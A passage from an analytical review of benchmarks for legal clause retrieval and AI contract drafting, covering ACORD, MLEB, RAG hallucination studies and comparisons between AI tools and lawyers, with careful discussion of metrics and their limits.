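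The second number is more relevant than the first to someone who needs a good precedent. If a query has at least five clauses with four or more stars, a precision of 62.1% means that about three of the top five results are good and two are not. Wang and colleagues found 4-star precision below 50% on 40% of queries, so the other queries must average more than 70% for the overall average to reach 62.1%. The tool does well on some requests and badly on others, and a user who can't judge clauses has no obvious way to tell which kind they have made.

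These percentages come from only 57 test queries, half of the 114, so 40% is about 23 queries. If the test queries were a random sample of lawyers' requests, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 53%. Each category has only about six test queries, too few to say with much confidence that a tool is good at indemnities and bad at covenants.

An NDCG@5 of 79.1% does not prove that the system could rank clauses by quality, because a tool that put relevant clauses in random order could get a similar score. Suppose a query has ten relevant clauses, of which two have five stars, four have four stars and four have three. If a tool always found these ten and showed five of them in random order, its NDCG@5 would average 79% and its 4-star precision@5 would average 60%.

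That mix of stars is invented. The real system surely made different mistakes, including returning some irrelevant clauses, and it may well have had some ability to distinguish good clauses from bad. But the two averages are about what one would expect from software that always identifies the right subject and then chooses at random among the clauses on it. Grading clauses one at a time could contribute to this problem, since a model that gives six clauses the same grade has no basis for ordering them. Comparing clauses in pairs would avoid such ties, but a shortlist of 100 contains 4,950 possible pairs.

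The 5-star figure is harder to interpret. The imaginary tool would score 50% on 5-star precision, because on average it would show one of the two five-star clauses. The real system scored 17.2%. It would be surprising if a language model were that much worse than chance at picking the best of the relevant clauses. Many queries may have no five-star clause and count as zero, which would lower the average however well the system ranked clauses. Or the most complete clauses may tend to be long, and the system may rank them below shorter ones that match the query more closely. Without knowing the reason, it would be unwise to conclude that search tools find only one in six of the best clauses. The 4-star figure is more reliable, and it is also poor.

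Fine-tuning (further training) on ACORD's own examples made little difference, perhaps because there were too few of them. The training set has 45% of the queries, or about 51, with perhaps 500 relevant clauses between them. A model would have to learn from these what makes a clause weak in each of nine categories, such as liability caps and indemnities. The result suggests that a little fine-tuning won't solve the problem, but it doesn't show that a model couldn't learn to judge clauses from many more examples.

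A real clause library may be harder or easier to search than ACORD. ACORD has about 1,100 rated clauses per query on average, so a shortlist of 100 covers 9% of them. In a collection of a million clauses, the same shortlist would cover 0.01%, and there would be far more near misses that could outrank the good clauses. But a larger collection would also contain more good clauses, and a user needs only one.

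The benchmark also has no score for the first result alone. NDCG gives that result extra weight but combines it with the other four. Scoring five results together suits a lawyer who reads the list and chooses, but a drafting tool that builds its text from the top clause, or a hurried user who copies it, depends on the first result.

### Short queries and long ones

One of the queries the systems handled badly in ACORD was "as-is clause", a term any commercial lawyer would know. Under such a clause, the buyer takes the goods or software in their present condition, with no promises about quality.

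The query's wording may help explain the result. Many word-matching programs discard very common words before they search, and "as" and "is" are on the usual lists. That leaves "clause", which is useless in a collection of clauses. An embedding model keeps all the words, but they give it little information. The relevant clauses also tend to be long disclaimers, in which "as is" may appear once among a hundred other words about warranties, fitness for purpose and so on.

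Longer queries produced better results, probably because they contain more of the words and ideas found in a good clause. For example, "as-is clause" might become "clause stating that the software is provided as is, without any express or implied warranty of quality or fitness". The added detail helps both word-matching retrievers and embedding models, and gives the reranker a clearer standard for grading. Lawyers wrote short, medium and long versions of the ACORD queries, and the dataset includes them so that other researchers can study the effect of query length.

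Non-experts need this improvement most but are the least able to get it. To ask for a liability cap with exceptions for fraud and gross negligence, a user must already know that liability caps usually need exceptions. A café owner is more likely to type "limit what I owe if something goes wrong". ACORD's queries all came from lawyers, so even the short ones use the right terms. Its scores are probably higher than a non-expert would get from the same software, but this dataset can't show by how much.

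Software could use query expansion, in which a language model turns the café owner's sentence into a longer, proper request before the search begins. Current models could easily add the usual exceptions to a liability cap. But the model would have to guess what the user left out, such as whether the café is the buyer or the seller. A wrong guess would produce a detailed query for the wrong clause, and the results would look like a very good match. Asking the user one or two questions first seems safer.

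### Do three-star clauses mislead people?

Wang and colleagues fear that mediocre clauses, those rated three stars, will lead non-experts to end up with poor contracts. They did not test this prediction, since their study included no users.

The scores do support one part of the argument, that the same software can be quite safe for a lawyer but risky for a non-expert. If a user can't judge the clauses at all and picks one of the best system's top five at random, the chance of getting a clause with fewer than four stars is at least 38%. The chance is higher if some queries have fewer than five good clauses, because the normalised measure doesn't penalise the system for that shortage. A lawyer with the same list only has to recognise a good clause, and the list usually contains at least one.

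However, the 38% includes some clauses rated one or two stars, which are easier to reject. A user who wanted a liability cap won't mistake a clause about governing law for one. People also don't pick at random. They might take the first result, the longest because it looks thorough, or the shortest because they can understand it. Any of these habits could lead to better or worse results than chance, and only experiments with users can show which.

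Trained attorneys with detailed guidelines still disagreed at a rate of 21%, so a lay user probably can't tell a three-star clause from a four-star one. But if the difference is that fine, it may also matter less. Presumably a good lawyer would have been happy to use some of the clauses rated below four stars.

A clause with a low rating isn't always harmful, either. A three-star clause lacks key details that the user asked for, but the user loses nothing if the deal doesn't need them. A landlord letting a garage, for example, might search for a full indemnity when a partial one would be adequate. If the missing details do matter, someone may add them later, since the retrieved clause is normally a starting point.

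It also depends on what the user would have done otherwise. Wang and colleagues compare a three-star clause with the better clauses the tool should have found. For many small businesses, the realistic alternatives are a chatbot's draft, a free template or no written clause at all. A three-star liability cap may well be better than all of these. The tool could then improve the average contract while still giving some users false confidence, which might lead them not to call a lawyer.

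The claim is plausible but unproven. Its strongest part is that a list of results does not warn users about weak clauses. A three-star clause at the top looks the same as a five-star clause would, and ranking it first is a kind of recommendation. The step from a lower rating to a worse contract is the weakest part, because ACORD's lawyers rated clauses but did not track what happened to people who used them.

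### Scores from newer models

The models that Wang and colleagues tested date from 2024. Language models have since become far better at close reading and at following detailed instructions, and both should help with grading clauses. A current model in the same setup would very likely score above 62.1%. However, there appear to be no published ACORD scores for the leading models of 2025 or 2026. The dataset's Hugging Face page has no leaderboard, and the Atticus Project lists no later results. The dataset is free to use, even commercially, so a vendor could test its own product on it and publish the score.

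*Deterministic Fuzzy Triage for Legal Compliance Classification and Evidence Retrieval* (Atri, 2026) later reported ACORD scores for a small model, but these are best ignored. The paper describes the dataset as insurance clauses rated against insurance rules and credits it to the wrong researchers. ACORD consists of commercial contract clauses, so it isn't clear that the scores measure the same thing as other ACORD results. The model is also much smaller than the ones in today's drafting tools, so its scores would be weak evidence about those tools even if the description were right.

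Work on graded ranking has continued with other data. *Cascading Circle Loss* (2026) describes a training method aimed at the weakness that ACORD exposed. It teaches an embedding model to order clauses by several grades of relevance, whereas ordinary training only separates right answers from wrong ones. For each query, the training example lists the clause that answers it directly, then partly relevant clauses, then wrong ones. The wrong clauses are those whose vectors are closest to the query's, so the model learns from the most confusing cases.

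The results can't show whether the weakness is gone, because the test used private data in six languages from DiliTrust, a legal software company. A human checked only the best clause for each query. Three language models assigned the relevance grades, including the middle grades that a weak but plausible clause would get. If those models fail to distinguish "paid" from "paid or payable", a search tool trained on their grades could have the same flaw and still get a perfect score.

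## Other tests of legal search: what they measure and what they leave out

Most newer tests of legal search, unlike ACORD, mark each result only as right or wrong. On those tests, a system that always put the weakest clause first could score as well as one that put the best first.

### Recognising a type of clause

*The Massive Legal Embedding Benchmark (MLEB)*, which the Australian company Isaacus published in October 2025, originally combined ten sets of legal texts, including court decisions, statutes and contracts. One set tests clause retrieval. Its makers chose 45 types of clause, wrote a one-sentence definition of each, and selected two typical examples of each. A termination for convenience clause, for example, "allows a contracting party to terminate the contract for any reason". The system receives a definition and has to find the examples that match it.

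If one example of a clause lets either party terminate and the other gives that right only to the customer, both count as equally correct, and the system gets full marks whichever it ranks first. The test's makers also chose clause types that overlap as little as possible, so the wrong answers are clauses about other matters, such as jury trials or payment currency, rather than worse versions of the right clause. One of the 45 types is the penalty clause, which punishes a party for failing to perform. Courts in England and the United States often refuse to enforce penalties, so a clause that the test counts as correct could be unenforceable.

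The scores use NDCG over the top ten results, on a scale of 0 to 100. In October 2025 Isaacus's own model, Kanon 2 Embedder, led the whole benchmark with 86.0, just ahead of Voyage 3 Large with 85.7. *GreenLeaf Law Embed Tiny* (Saka, 2026) reports figures from August 2026, in which Kanon 2 still leads, but with 81.9, and Voyage 4 Large has 81.1. The paper lists twelve tasks instead of ten, and Kanon 2's scores on contracts and regulation have not changed, so the drop comes from the case-law tasks and does not mean that the model has become worse. On contracts alone Voyage 4 Large leads with 87.7, less than two points above the best score of October 2025.

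A small model can recognise a clause's type. Saka's own model, which is small enough to run without a graphics processor, scored 81.7 on the clause set.

Isaacus has a commercial interest in these rankings. Its revenue comes from licensing, according to *Isaacus*, its entry in CodeX TechIndex, Stanford's directory of legal technology companies. Isaacus discloses that it made the leading model, and it has released the data so that others can repeat the tests. But a company that chooses the tasks can favour its own model without meaning to. *CanLegalRAGBench* (Zhao, Taranukhin and colleagues, 2026), an outside test on Canadian case law, found that Kanon 2 did slightly worse than general-purpose models. This result is weak evidence about contracts, where Isaacus's own figures put a competitor first.

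### Lawyers searching their colleagues' work

*Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (Stammbach, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that is closer to how drafters use precedents. Public defenders represent people too poor to hire a lawyer. When defenders in New Jersey get a case outside their specialism, they often ask colleagues for an old brief (a written argument to a court) and reuse parts of it. The researchers built a tool to search the office's 2,896 appellate briefs and its internal guidance, split into about 140,000 paragraphs. Experienced defenders entered 194 queries and marked up to five results for each as relevant or irrelevant. They judged 66% of these results to be relevant.

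The office's files are confidential, so the researchers also made a public version with 170 of the queries and 96,032 paragraphs from public documents. The best of eight retrievers put only 37.1% of the known relevant paragraphs in its top five, far below the MLEB scores. The researchers labelled at most seven paragraphs per query, so some good results probably went uncredited. Real queries such as "803(c)(27)", the number of a rule of evidence, are also much harder than tidy definitions.

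Stammbach and colleagues then tested whether rerankers could separate the relevant results from the irrelevant ones. They compared six off-the-shelf models with a trivial rule that accepts every result. The main measure was F1, which combines precision (the share of accepted results that are relevant) with recall (the share of relevant results that the model accepts):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

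Accepting everything gives 100% recall and, on the held-out queries, 67.1% precision, for an F1 of 80.3%. Only one off-the-shelf reranker had a higher F1.

| Reranker | Precision | Recall | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept every result | 67.1% | 100% | 80.3% | 67.1% |
| BGE large | 78.1% | 56.2% | 65.4% | 62.4% |
| Jina v2 | 81.1% | 67.4% | 73.6% | 69.5% |
| Llama 3.1 | 80.5% | 78.7% | 79.5% | 74.5% |
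| Qwen3 8B | 71.9% | 97.8% | 82.9% | 74.5% |
| Qwen3 8B, fine-tuned | 87.0% | 89.9% | 88.4% | 85.1% |

F1 favors the trivial rule here because most of the results were relevant to begin with. All six off-the-shelf models had better precision than the rule, and four had better accuracy, which is the share of results classified correctly. A non-expert user may care more about precision, since missing a good result does less harm than seeing a bad one that looks approved. The rerankers therefore had some use, but most of them discarded many good results.

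Fine-tuning on the defenders' own judgments helped much more, cutting the share of accepted results that were irrelevant from 28% to 13%. The held-out test used only a fifth of the queries, or about 39, so the exact gain is uncertain. In ACORD, fine-tuning hardly helped, perhaps because the training set had a third as many queries, or because relevance is easier to learn than quality. A law firm could collect such judgments from its own lawyers, but a café owner has nobody to provide them.

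Training on other legal data can make search worse. Stammbach and colleagues fine-tuned four retrievers on LePaRD, a large dataset built from quotations in American court decisions, and all four then did worse on the defenders' queries. One went from finding 27.4% of the relevant paragraphs to finding 9.6%. A vendor's statement that its model has trained on millions of legal documents is therefore weak evidence that the model will search well.

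The retrievers also had trouble distinguishing arguments by which side they help. Prosecutors typically use rule 404(b) to introduce a defendant's past acts as evidence. In "reverse 404(b)", the defence introduces someone else's past acts to clear the defendant. When a defender searched for "reverse 404b", the embedding models returned only paragraphs about the ordinary rule. A buyer who searches for a liability cap and gets one written for sellers has much the same problem.

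Even this study doesn't measure drafting quality. Under the guidelines for the public dataset, a paragraph counts as useful if it would plausibly help a defender with that query, so a clumsy paragraph that cites the right case passes. The office partly addresses quality by searching only briefs that its experienced appellate lawyers wrote.

### What splitting a contract leaves behind

ACORD and MLEB give the search system complete clauses. Many commercial tools instead split whole contracts into short passages and compute a vector for each. This may separate a passage from the text needed to understand it.

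Suppose a search returns a passage that caps the supplier's liability at "the Fees", but not the definition ten pages earlier, which says "Fees" means the sums paid in the previous month. A buyer could easily read the cap as the full contract price. The exceptions for fraud might be in the next passage, and a phrase like "subject to Section 12.4" might refer to a section the user never sees.

*Towards Reliable Retrieval in RAG Systems for Large Legal Datasets* (Reuter, Lingenberg and colleagues, 2025) gives a real example from a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract to keep information secret. The question was whether the recipient could independently develop similar information. The answer requires both an opening sentence stating that the recipient's duties "shall not apply" to certain information and item (d) in the list below it, which covers independently developed information.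 The paper's improved system ranked item (d) first, without the opening sentence. Someone who saw only item (d) could not tell whether it was an exception to the duty of secrecy or part of it.

Reuter and colleagues mainly studied a different error, in which the passage comes from the wrong contract. They used LegalBench-RAG, a 2024 benchmark by Pipitone and Alami. Zhao and colleagues count 6,858 questions about 714 documents in it. The documents are commercial contracts, merger agreements, NDAs and privacy policies. A typical question is about what a named document provides, and the system has to find the passages that answer it.

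When a standard system searched 362 NDAs using passages of 500 characters (about 80 words), over 95% of its results came from the wrong document. Choosing at random would be wrong about 99.7% of the time, so the system could barely distinguish one agreement from another. This is because NDAs are nearly identical apart from names, dates and a few terms, and most passages don't contain the party's name. The embedding model was from 2023 and newer ones are better, but no model can determine whose contract a passage came from if the passage doesn't identify the party.

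To address this, they had a language model summarise each document in about 150 characters, then put that summary at the start of every passage from the document. A passage from the NDA in the example then begins with the company's name. This roughly halved how often passages came from the wrong document across the benchmark, and it required only one extra model call per document. However, about 19% of passages still came from the wrong one on average, and the system found only 42% of the relevant text.

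Two legal experts helped design a more detailed summary that listed details such as the parties, the exclusions and the governing law. It worked no better than the generic one. In the NDA example, the system found the right agreement but retrieved its useless introductory paragraph. The researchers suspect that a small embedding model can't fit so much detail into one vector along with the passage.

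Longer passages keep more of a clause together, but they don't always improve retrieval. When Reuter and colleagues lengthened passages from 500 to 800 characters with the same short summary, the wrong-document rate rose from 19% to 35%. Zhao and colleagues generally got better results with longer passages, up to about 8,000 characters, but they searched court decisions, which differ from each other much more than NDAs do.

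The wrong-document error matters when a user asks what a signed contract provides, because the answer must come from that contract. The 95% figure greatly overstates the danger for drafting, since a user looking for a precedent may be happy with a good clause from any contract. The error still matters in drafting when the user asks for wording from a particular approved template, or when a tool combines a liability cap from one contract with definitions from another.

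Retrieval mistakes also affect what a RAG tool writes. In *Legal RAG Bench*, Butler and Butler (2026) tested three embedding models with two leading language models on 100 criminal-law questions, and found that the choice of embedding model affected the results more than the choice of language model. They concluded that retrieval failures cause many of the errors people call hallucinations. They work for Isaacus, which sells retrieval models, so an independent replication would be useful.

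### Agents that search more than once

Newer systems can search more than once. An agent can read the first results, find an undefined term, search for its definition and then try again. Work from 2026 suggests that this helps with the problems caused by splitting documents.

In *AgentTune*, Lyngkhoi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) generated questions about 90 commercial contracts. Each question requires at least two pieces of text, such as an obligation and the definition it depends on. A single search for eight passages found enough to answer 68.3% of the questions, 25 percentage points below the 93.3% possible with perfect retrieval. The researchers then trained a fairly small model to answer by searching repeatedly. Its exact-answer rate rose from 60% to 69%, while searches per question fell slightly, from 3.0 to 2.9. The model searched repeatedly both before and after training, so the improvement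 doesn't show how much repeated searching adds by itself.

The same agent also improved on NDAs it had not trained on. The right document appeared among its eight passages for 69% of questions, up from 58%, but the agent still missed the right agreement for nearly a third.

Other comparisons better isolate the effect of repeated searching. In *Legal-R1* (2026), a legal reasoning system that decides when to search scored 57.4, against 54.7 with exactly three searches and 54.0 with one. Outside law, *AgenticRAG* (2026) reports a much larger gain. Average recall from the first result alone rose from 8.4% with a single search to 49.6% with an agent, although the underlying search tool traded some accuracy for speed. The agent's main weakness was queries with many right answers. A search for a precedent is usually that kind of query, because a decent clause library has dozens of liability caps.

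Repeated searching may help non-experts most. Zhao and colleagues used a language model to write queries in the style of lawyers and lay people. With basic search, the lawyer-style queries always did better. The gap narrowed when a model drafted an answer, added it to the query and searched again, probably because the drafts contained legal terms that the lay queries lacked. This is some of the evidence that ACORD could not provide, because it has only lawyers' queries. But real lay people may write less clearly than the model did, and the questions were about case law rather than contract clauses.

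A current language model can also read a whole contract without splitting it, which Reuter and colleagues mention as a possible alternative. This should largely solve the problem of lost definitions within one contract, but a drafter with thousands of contracts still needs a way to choose which ones the model reads.

Agents probably choose better clauses, since they can open several candidates, follow their cross-references and compare them, but none of this shows that they do. The tests reward an agent for finding an answer, and Lyngkhoi and colleagues also rewarded theirs for using few searches. That makes sense when a question has one right answer, but an agent rewarded this way might stop at the first plausible liability cap when a careful lawyer would look at five.

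### Tests of the clause itself

Some recent tests look for faults in clauses, but they don't test how a search system ranks them. *Better Call CLAUSE* (2025) tests whether language models can detect problems such as ambiguous wording and missing terms. *RagHarnessDebugger* (2026) describes earlier work on "contract smells", which are surface signs of poor drafting, such as redundant language and overlong clauses, that software can detect. A check for these signs would not flag a clause for capping liability at the amount "paid" instead of "paid or payable", since "paid" is shorter. *Beyond Accuracy and Surface Fluency* has a rubric for drafting quality, but applies it to clauses that models wrote.

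*Capital Markets LLM Reliability Score (CM-LRS)* (2026) includes a task called "precedent retrieval", with five queries over 30 financing documents, such as finding every term that lets investors demand repayment when a company changes hands. An answer that invents a source clause or attributes one to the wrong document gets zero on one part of the score. This is a sensible check on where a clause came from, but a badly drafted clause with an accurate citation would pass it.

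A Japanese test in *XLaw-JP-27B* (2026) comes closer to measuring the judgment a drafter needs. The model reads a scenario and a clause proposed by the other side, then lists the risks to its client, suggests points to negotiate and revises the clause. Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, grades the response against three to six points from the official commentary on a set of model contracts. Open models with 27 billion parameters covered 24% to 27% of the points in the commentary. One of them scored 83% on a separate drafting task. The two scores measure different things, and larger models would probably do better on both, but the gap suggests that a model can draft a respectable clause and still miss most of the risks in a clause it is asked to review.

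ACORD still seems to be the only public test in which lawyers rated competing clauses and a search system had to rank the better ones first. The newer tests show that the best systems are good at finding relevant text, but nobody has yet shown that these systems are as good at choosing well-drafted text.

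## Tests of generated text: does a weak source become a weak draft?

When a search returns a weak clause, the language model that writes the draft might correct the fault, copy it or add another. Most tests of generated legal text measure only whether the text agrees with its sources. Such tests help catch invented law, but they can't show whether a clause is good.

### Agreement with the sources

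For *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), Magesh, Surani and colleagues put 202 legal questions to three commercial research tools and graded the answers by hand. The sellers had advertised these tools, or the technology behind them, as avoiding or eliminating hallucinations. The researchers registered their questions in advance so they could not later pick ones that made the tools look bad. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it. Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on just over one question in six, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on one in three. GPT-4, which had no search system, did worse than all three.

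Ask Practical Law AI most resembles a drafting tool with an approved clause library, because it searches only articles by the publisher's own lawyers. It gave incomplete answers to 62% of the questions. Its full answers were wrong nearly as often as they were right, so vetting the sources did not make the output reliable.

Many of the mistakes began with the search. Magesh and colleagues compared each hallucinated answer with the documents the tool had retrieved. Poor retrieval contributed to 20% to 47% of the hallucinations, depending on the tool. Sources that did not apply, such as overruled cases, contributed to 23% to 38%. Lexis+ AI, for example, answered a question about the "moral wrong doctrine" using a source about "moral turpitude", a different idea. Errors of reasoning contributed to 28% to 61%, and many answers had more than one cause.

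These tests took place in spring 2024 and used deliberately hard questions, so the rates are a poor guide to how often a current tool gets an ordinary question wrong. A more recent study, *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026), still found many unsupported statements. It examined eight RAG systems, each pairing one of two retrievers (BM25 or an embedding model called E5) with one of four language models, which ranged from a small Llama model to GPT-5. Each system answered 317 questions about the European Union's data protection law (the GDPR) or Luxembourg's civil code.

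The share of answers with at least one unsupported claim ranged from 8%, for GPT-5 with BM25 on the civil code, to 48%, for the small Llama model with E5 on the GDPR.

Most of the faulty answers contained only one unsupported claim. On the GDPR, GPT-5 with BM25 made about 18 claims per answer. Only 1.5% of its claims lacked support, but 20% of its answers contained at least one unsupported claim. If errors were independent, a 1.5% error rate would affect about 24% of answers of that length, which is close to the observed figure. A long contract contains far more than 18 statements, so even a very accurate model will usually add something that isn't in its sources.

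Das and colleagues also tried 142 questions that an outside legal expert had written. The rates were similar, from 4% to 42%, but GPT-5 no longer did best. On the civil code with BM25, 34% of its answers contained an unsupported claim, compared with 10% for GPT-4. GPT-5's answers were nearly twice as long, which probably explains part of the difference.

### Lay questions and false assumptions

Das and colleagues' results give little support to their conclusion that questions from non-experts are particularly hard for these systems. They sorted the questions by who might ask them: a legal expert, a civil officer or a citizen. Across eight systems and two bodies of law, citizens' questions had a higher rate of faulty answers than experts' questions in only four of 16 comparisons. Both GPT-5 systems did better on citizens' questions for both bodies of law.

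The groups also asked about different things. One citizen asked about the minimum age at which a child can consent to the use of personal data, which the GDPR states. One expert asked about the conditions for sending data abroad without the usual safeguards. The comparison therefore can't show what happens when a lay person asks for the same thing in less precise words. Better evidence on that comes from Zhao and colleagues' experiment with lay and lawyer-style queries, in which lay wording made basic search worse.

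False assumptions may be a bigger problem for non-experts. One test question asked how the GDPR requires companies to submit their assessments to a public registry, which it doesn't. Many systems accepted the premise and described a procedure that doesn't exist. Similarly, a business owner might ask for a clause that the law doesn't allow and get a polished version of it.

The evidence that false premises lead to more faulty answers is mixed, though. GPT-5 with BM25 gave faulty answers to 31% of the outside expert's GDPR questions that had a false premise, compared with 23% of all the expert's GDPR questions. Only 26 questions had a false premise, so the difference could be chance. Magesh and colleagues found that the tools they tested were most accurate on false-premise questions and often corrected the user.

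The hallucination rates depend on a fallible checker. The test behind these results, described in *Fine-grained Claim-level RAG Benchmark for Law* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026), used a program to split each answer into claims and GPT-4 to decide whether the evidence supported, contradicted or did not settle each one. The splitting worked well, with 98% of the extracted claims valid. But the checker identified only one of the seven contradicted claims that a legal expert found in the GDPR sample, and it raised dozens of false alarms.

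This may help explain an inconsistency in the later study. Its main rate counts contradicted claims and other unsupported ones, while a stricter rate counts only contradicted claims. The stricter rate should therefore never exceed the main one, but for GPT-5 with BM25 on the civil code, it is twice as high. The range of 8% to 48% is best read as a rough estimate.

### How a faithful draft can get full marks for a bad clause

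Even a perfect checker would miss the problem with a weak precedent. Magesh and colleagues point out that computer scientists usually call a text "grounded" if it agrees with the documents the model received, even if those documents are inaccurate or irrelevant. They used a stricter legal meaning, which requires an answer to rest on the law that applies. That works for legal research, but a contract clause is usually not true or false in this way. For example, a liability cap at the amount "paid" is a valid term but bad for the buyer.

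Suppose a tool retrieves a clause that caps the seller's liability at the amount paid and applies the cap to all claims under the contract. One draft repeats both statements. Another raises the cap to the amount "paid or payable", still applies it to all claims, and adds an exception for fraud. A simple test of faithfulness checks each statement in a draft against the retrieved clause. The last column uses the figures from the earlier liability cap example.

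| Draft | Statements supported by the source | Faithfulness | Buyer's uncovered loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the source | 2 of 2 | 100% | 70,000 |
| Improves the source | 1 of 3 | 33% | 0 |

The better draft gets the lower score because the test counts both improvements as unsupported. A developer who tunes a drafting tool to score well on such a test would train it to leave bad clauses unchanged.

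A good reference draft would solve this. Das and colleagues compared each claim with a reference answer as well as with the retrieved text. If a lawyer wrote a sound reference clause, the same method would sort the statements in a draft like this:

| | In the lawyer's reference clause | Missing from the reference clause |
|---|---|---|
| Supported by the retrieved clause | Good wording kept | Possible fault copied |
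| Not supported by the retrieved clause | Fault repaired | Possible fault added |

The GDPR results can't directly replace such a test. About 49% of the claims that GPT-5 made with BM25 were supported by the retrieved passages but did not appear in the reference answer. In this table they would count as possible copied faults. Because the passages came from the law itself, most of these claims were probably true details that the short reference answer left out. Clauses retrieved from a library may be faulty, so the same can't be assumed of claims based on them.

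### The quality of the clauses that models write

Some studies grade the draft itself. For *Beyond Accuracy and Surface Fluency*, Narayanan and Singh had four small, cheap models write 22 types of clause, such as indemnities and privacy terms. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Nano, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Each prompt covered one type of clause, targeted one of 34 ways a clause can fail, and specified a contract with a business, a consumer or a government, which made 2,244 prompts per model.

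Other language models then scored every clause on nine aspects, including legal soundness, completeness and clarity. The scores run from 1, for a clause that is ready to use, to 5, for one that is likely to be void, illegal or the cause of a lawsuit. The clause's overall risk is its worst score:

R(x) = max s(x, d), over all aspects d

Here x is the clause and s(x, d) is its score on aspect d. A clause that scores 1 on eight aspects and 4 on the ninth averages 1.3, which looks excellent, but this rule puts it at level 4. The rule's result is closer to how contracts work, since clear wording elsewhere in a liability cap doesn't help a buyer who loses money because of the word "paid".

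The rule also magnifies the judges' mistakes. Suppose a judge wrongly finds a serious problem with a sound clause 5% of the time on each aspect. If those errors are independent, the judge will rate 37% of sound clauses as risky.

| Risk level | Meaning | Clauses | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ready to use | 2,120 | 23.9% |
| 2 | Generally safe | 1,493 | 16.8% |
| 3 | Ambiguous or risk-prone | 3,222 | 36.3% |
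| 4 | Problematic or possibly unenforceable | 2,027 | 22.9% |
| 5 | Highly dangerous | 7 | under 0.1% |

About 59% of the clauses were at level 3 or 4. The clause counts add up to 8,869, although the paper also gives the total as 8,956, a difference too small to matter much.

The choice of model made a large difference. For GPT-5.4 Nano, 12.8% of clauses were at the two worst levels, compared with 27.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Clauses for consumer contracts were the riskiest, often because the models wrote terms that were too harsh on the consumer, such as very broad disclaimers. A shop owner might like such a clause without realising that a court could refuse to enforce it.

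Under one of the weak clauses, the provider's liability "shall not exceed fees paid under this agreement". Narayanan and Singh fault it for lacking exceptions for fraud, breach of confidentiality and infringement of intellectual property. It also has the problem with "paid" that an attorney noted in ACORD, even though the model had no retrieved clause to copy. Models can evidently pick up weak wording from their training data, so it would remain a risk even without the search system.

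The 59% shouldn't be read as the rate at which people get bad clauses from AI, because the prompts targeted known weak points and larger models would very likely do better. Using models as judges is also questionable. One of the three, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, graded its own clauses as well as those of other models, though any bias can't have improved its results much, since it had the largest share of high-risk clauses. The researchers planned human review of only about 10% of the outputs.

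Model judges can also be too generous. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025), GPT-4o marked three models' answers to a Polish legal exam and gave all three higher scores than the human examiners did. If the judges in the clause study were equally lenient, the true share of risky clauses would be higher than 59%. The worst-score rule, however, raises the reported share, and there is no good way to tell which effect is larger.

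### Comparisons with lawyers

The rate of bad AI drafts is hard to judge without a comparable rate for lawyers. The research group LegalBenchmarks.ai gave the same 30 drafting tasks to 13 AI tools and to in-house lawyers with an average of ten years' experience. According to LawNext's *AI Tools Match or Exceed Human Lawyers in Contract Drafting Benchmark Study* (2025), the lawyers produced a reliable first draft 56.7% of the time, and the tools averaged 57%. The best tool, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 73.3% and the best lawyer reached 70%, a difference of one draft if both completed all 30 tasks.

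The researchers used automated scoring and expert review to judge whether each draft was reliable, meaning factually accurate and legally adequate. The result undermines the assumption that a lawyer's draft is a safe standard and that AI falls short of it. These were first drafts, and the lawyers spent an average of nearly 13 minutes on each. Most lawyers would presumably check their work again before anyone signed it, whereas a non-expert user might not.

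The tools also pointed out problems more often than the lawyers did. In high-risk tasks, specialised legal tools gave an explicit warning in 83% of their outputs and general chatbots in 55%, while the lawyers gave none. For example, the tools warned that a penalty clause might be unenforceable under New York law. The lawyers may have known this too, but a lawyer asked only for a clause might raise the risk with the client separately, so their lack of warnings could partly reflect how the study collected the drafts.

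The lawyers did better at combining several sources and at avoiding needless concessions to the other side. In one task with a template, a term sheet and emails, only the human lawyer copied the company's details in full from a screenshot. Current models read images much better, so they may no longer fail this way. Needless concessions are harder to prevent, because often no document records which concessions a client can accept.

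Newer tests cover stronger models, but vendors run many of them. GC AI's *In-House Legal Bench* puts the company's own product seven percentage points ahead of ChatGPT with GPT-5.5, and further ahead of Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The LegalBenchmarks.ai study, which also included GC AI, found that specialised tools did not meaningfully outperform general ones. LegalOn's *The Contract Review Benchmark 2026* likewise favours LegalOn. A language model compared each pair of contract reviews in both orders, with no information about who had written them. These are sensible precautions against bias in the judging, but the company still chose the test.

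RedlineBench, a negotiation test by micro1 and Crosby, comes closer to the problem of weak sources. Models mark up software contracts over several rounds, and attorneys wrote the scoring criteria. GPT-5.5 had the highest overall score. To do well, a model has to change unfavourable wording in the text it receives. However, a negotiator expects such wording in the other side's draft, while a drafting tool may treat a retrieved clause as an example to follow.

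*Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Nyarko, Salinas and colleagues, 2026) provides good evidence that models understand contract law. Sixteen American law professors wrote 40 questions of the kind that contract law students ask, along with answers. They then compared human and AI answers without knowing which was which, and preferred the AI answers in 75% of 2,918 comparisons. They flagged 3.5% of the AI answers as harmful to students, compared with 12.1% of their colleagues' answers.

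Stanford Law School's *AI Outperforms Law Professors in Stanford Law Study* reports that the researchers matched the AI answers to the human ones in length and structure, so the AI answers did not win by being longer. The systems were Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, according to a Reuters report quoted in beSpacific's *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, and stronger models have since come out.

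This makes it hard to argue that models write weak clauses because they don't know the law. But explaining a rule when a student asks about it is easier than noticing, unasked, that a clause breaks it. The Japanese test described earlier supports this, though its models were much smaller than the leading ones.

### Do models repair weak sources or copy them?

Strong models might make poor search results harmless. Their training data includes many liability caps and they can list the usual exceptions, so they may add what a retrieved clause lacks. Magesh and colleagues describe one possible mechanism, in which a model follows a rule that is common in its training data even when a retrieved text contains a different one. This would help if the retrieved clause is worse than usual, but would do harm if an expert had departed from the usual wording for a good reason.

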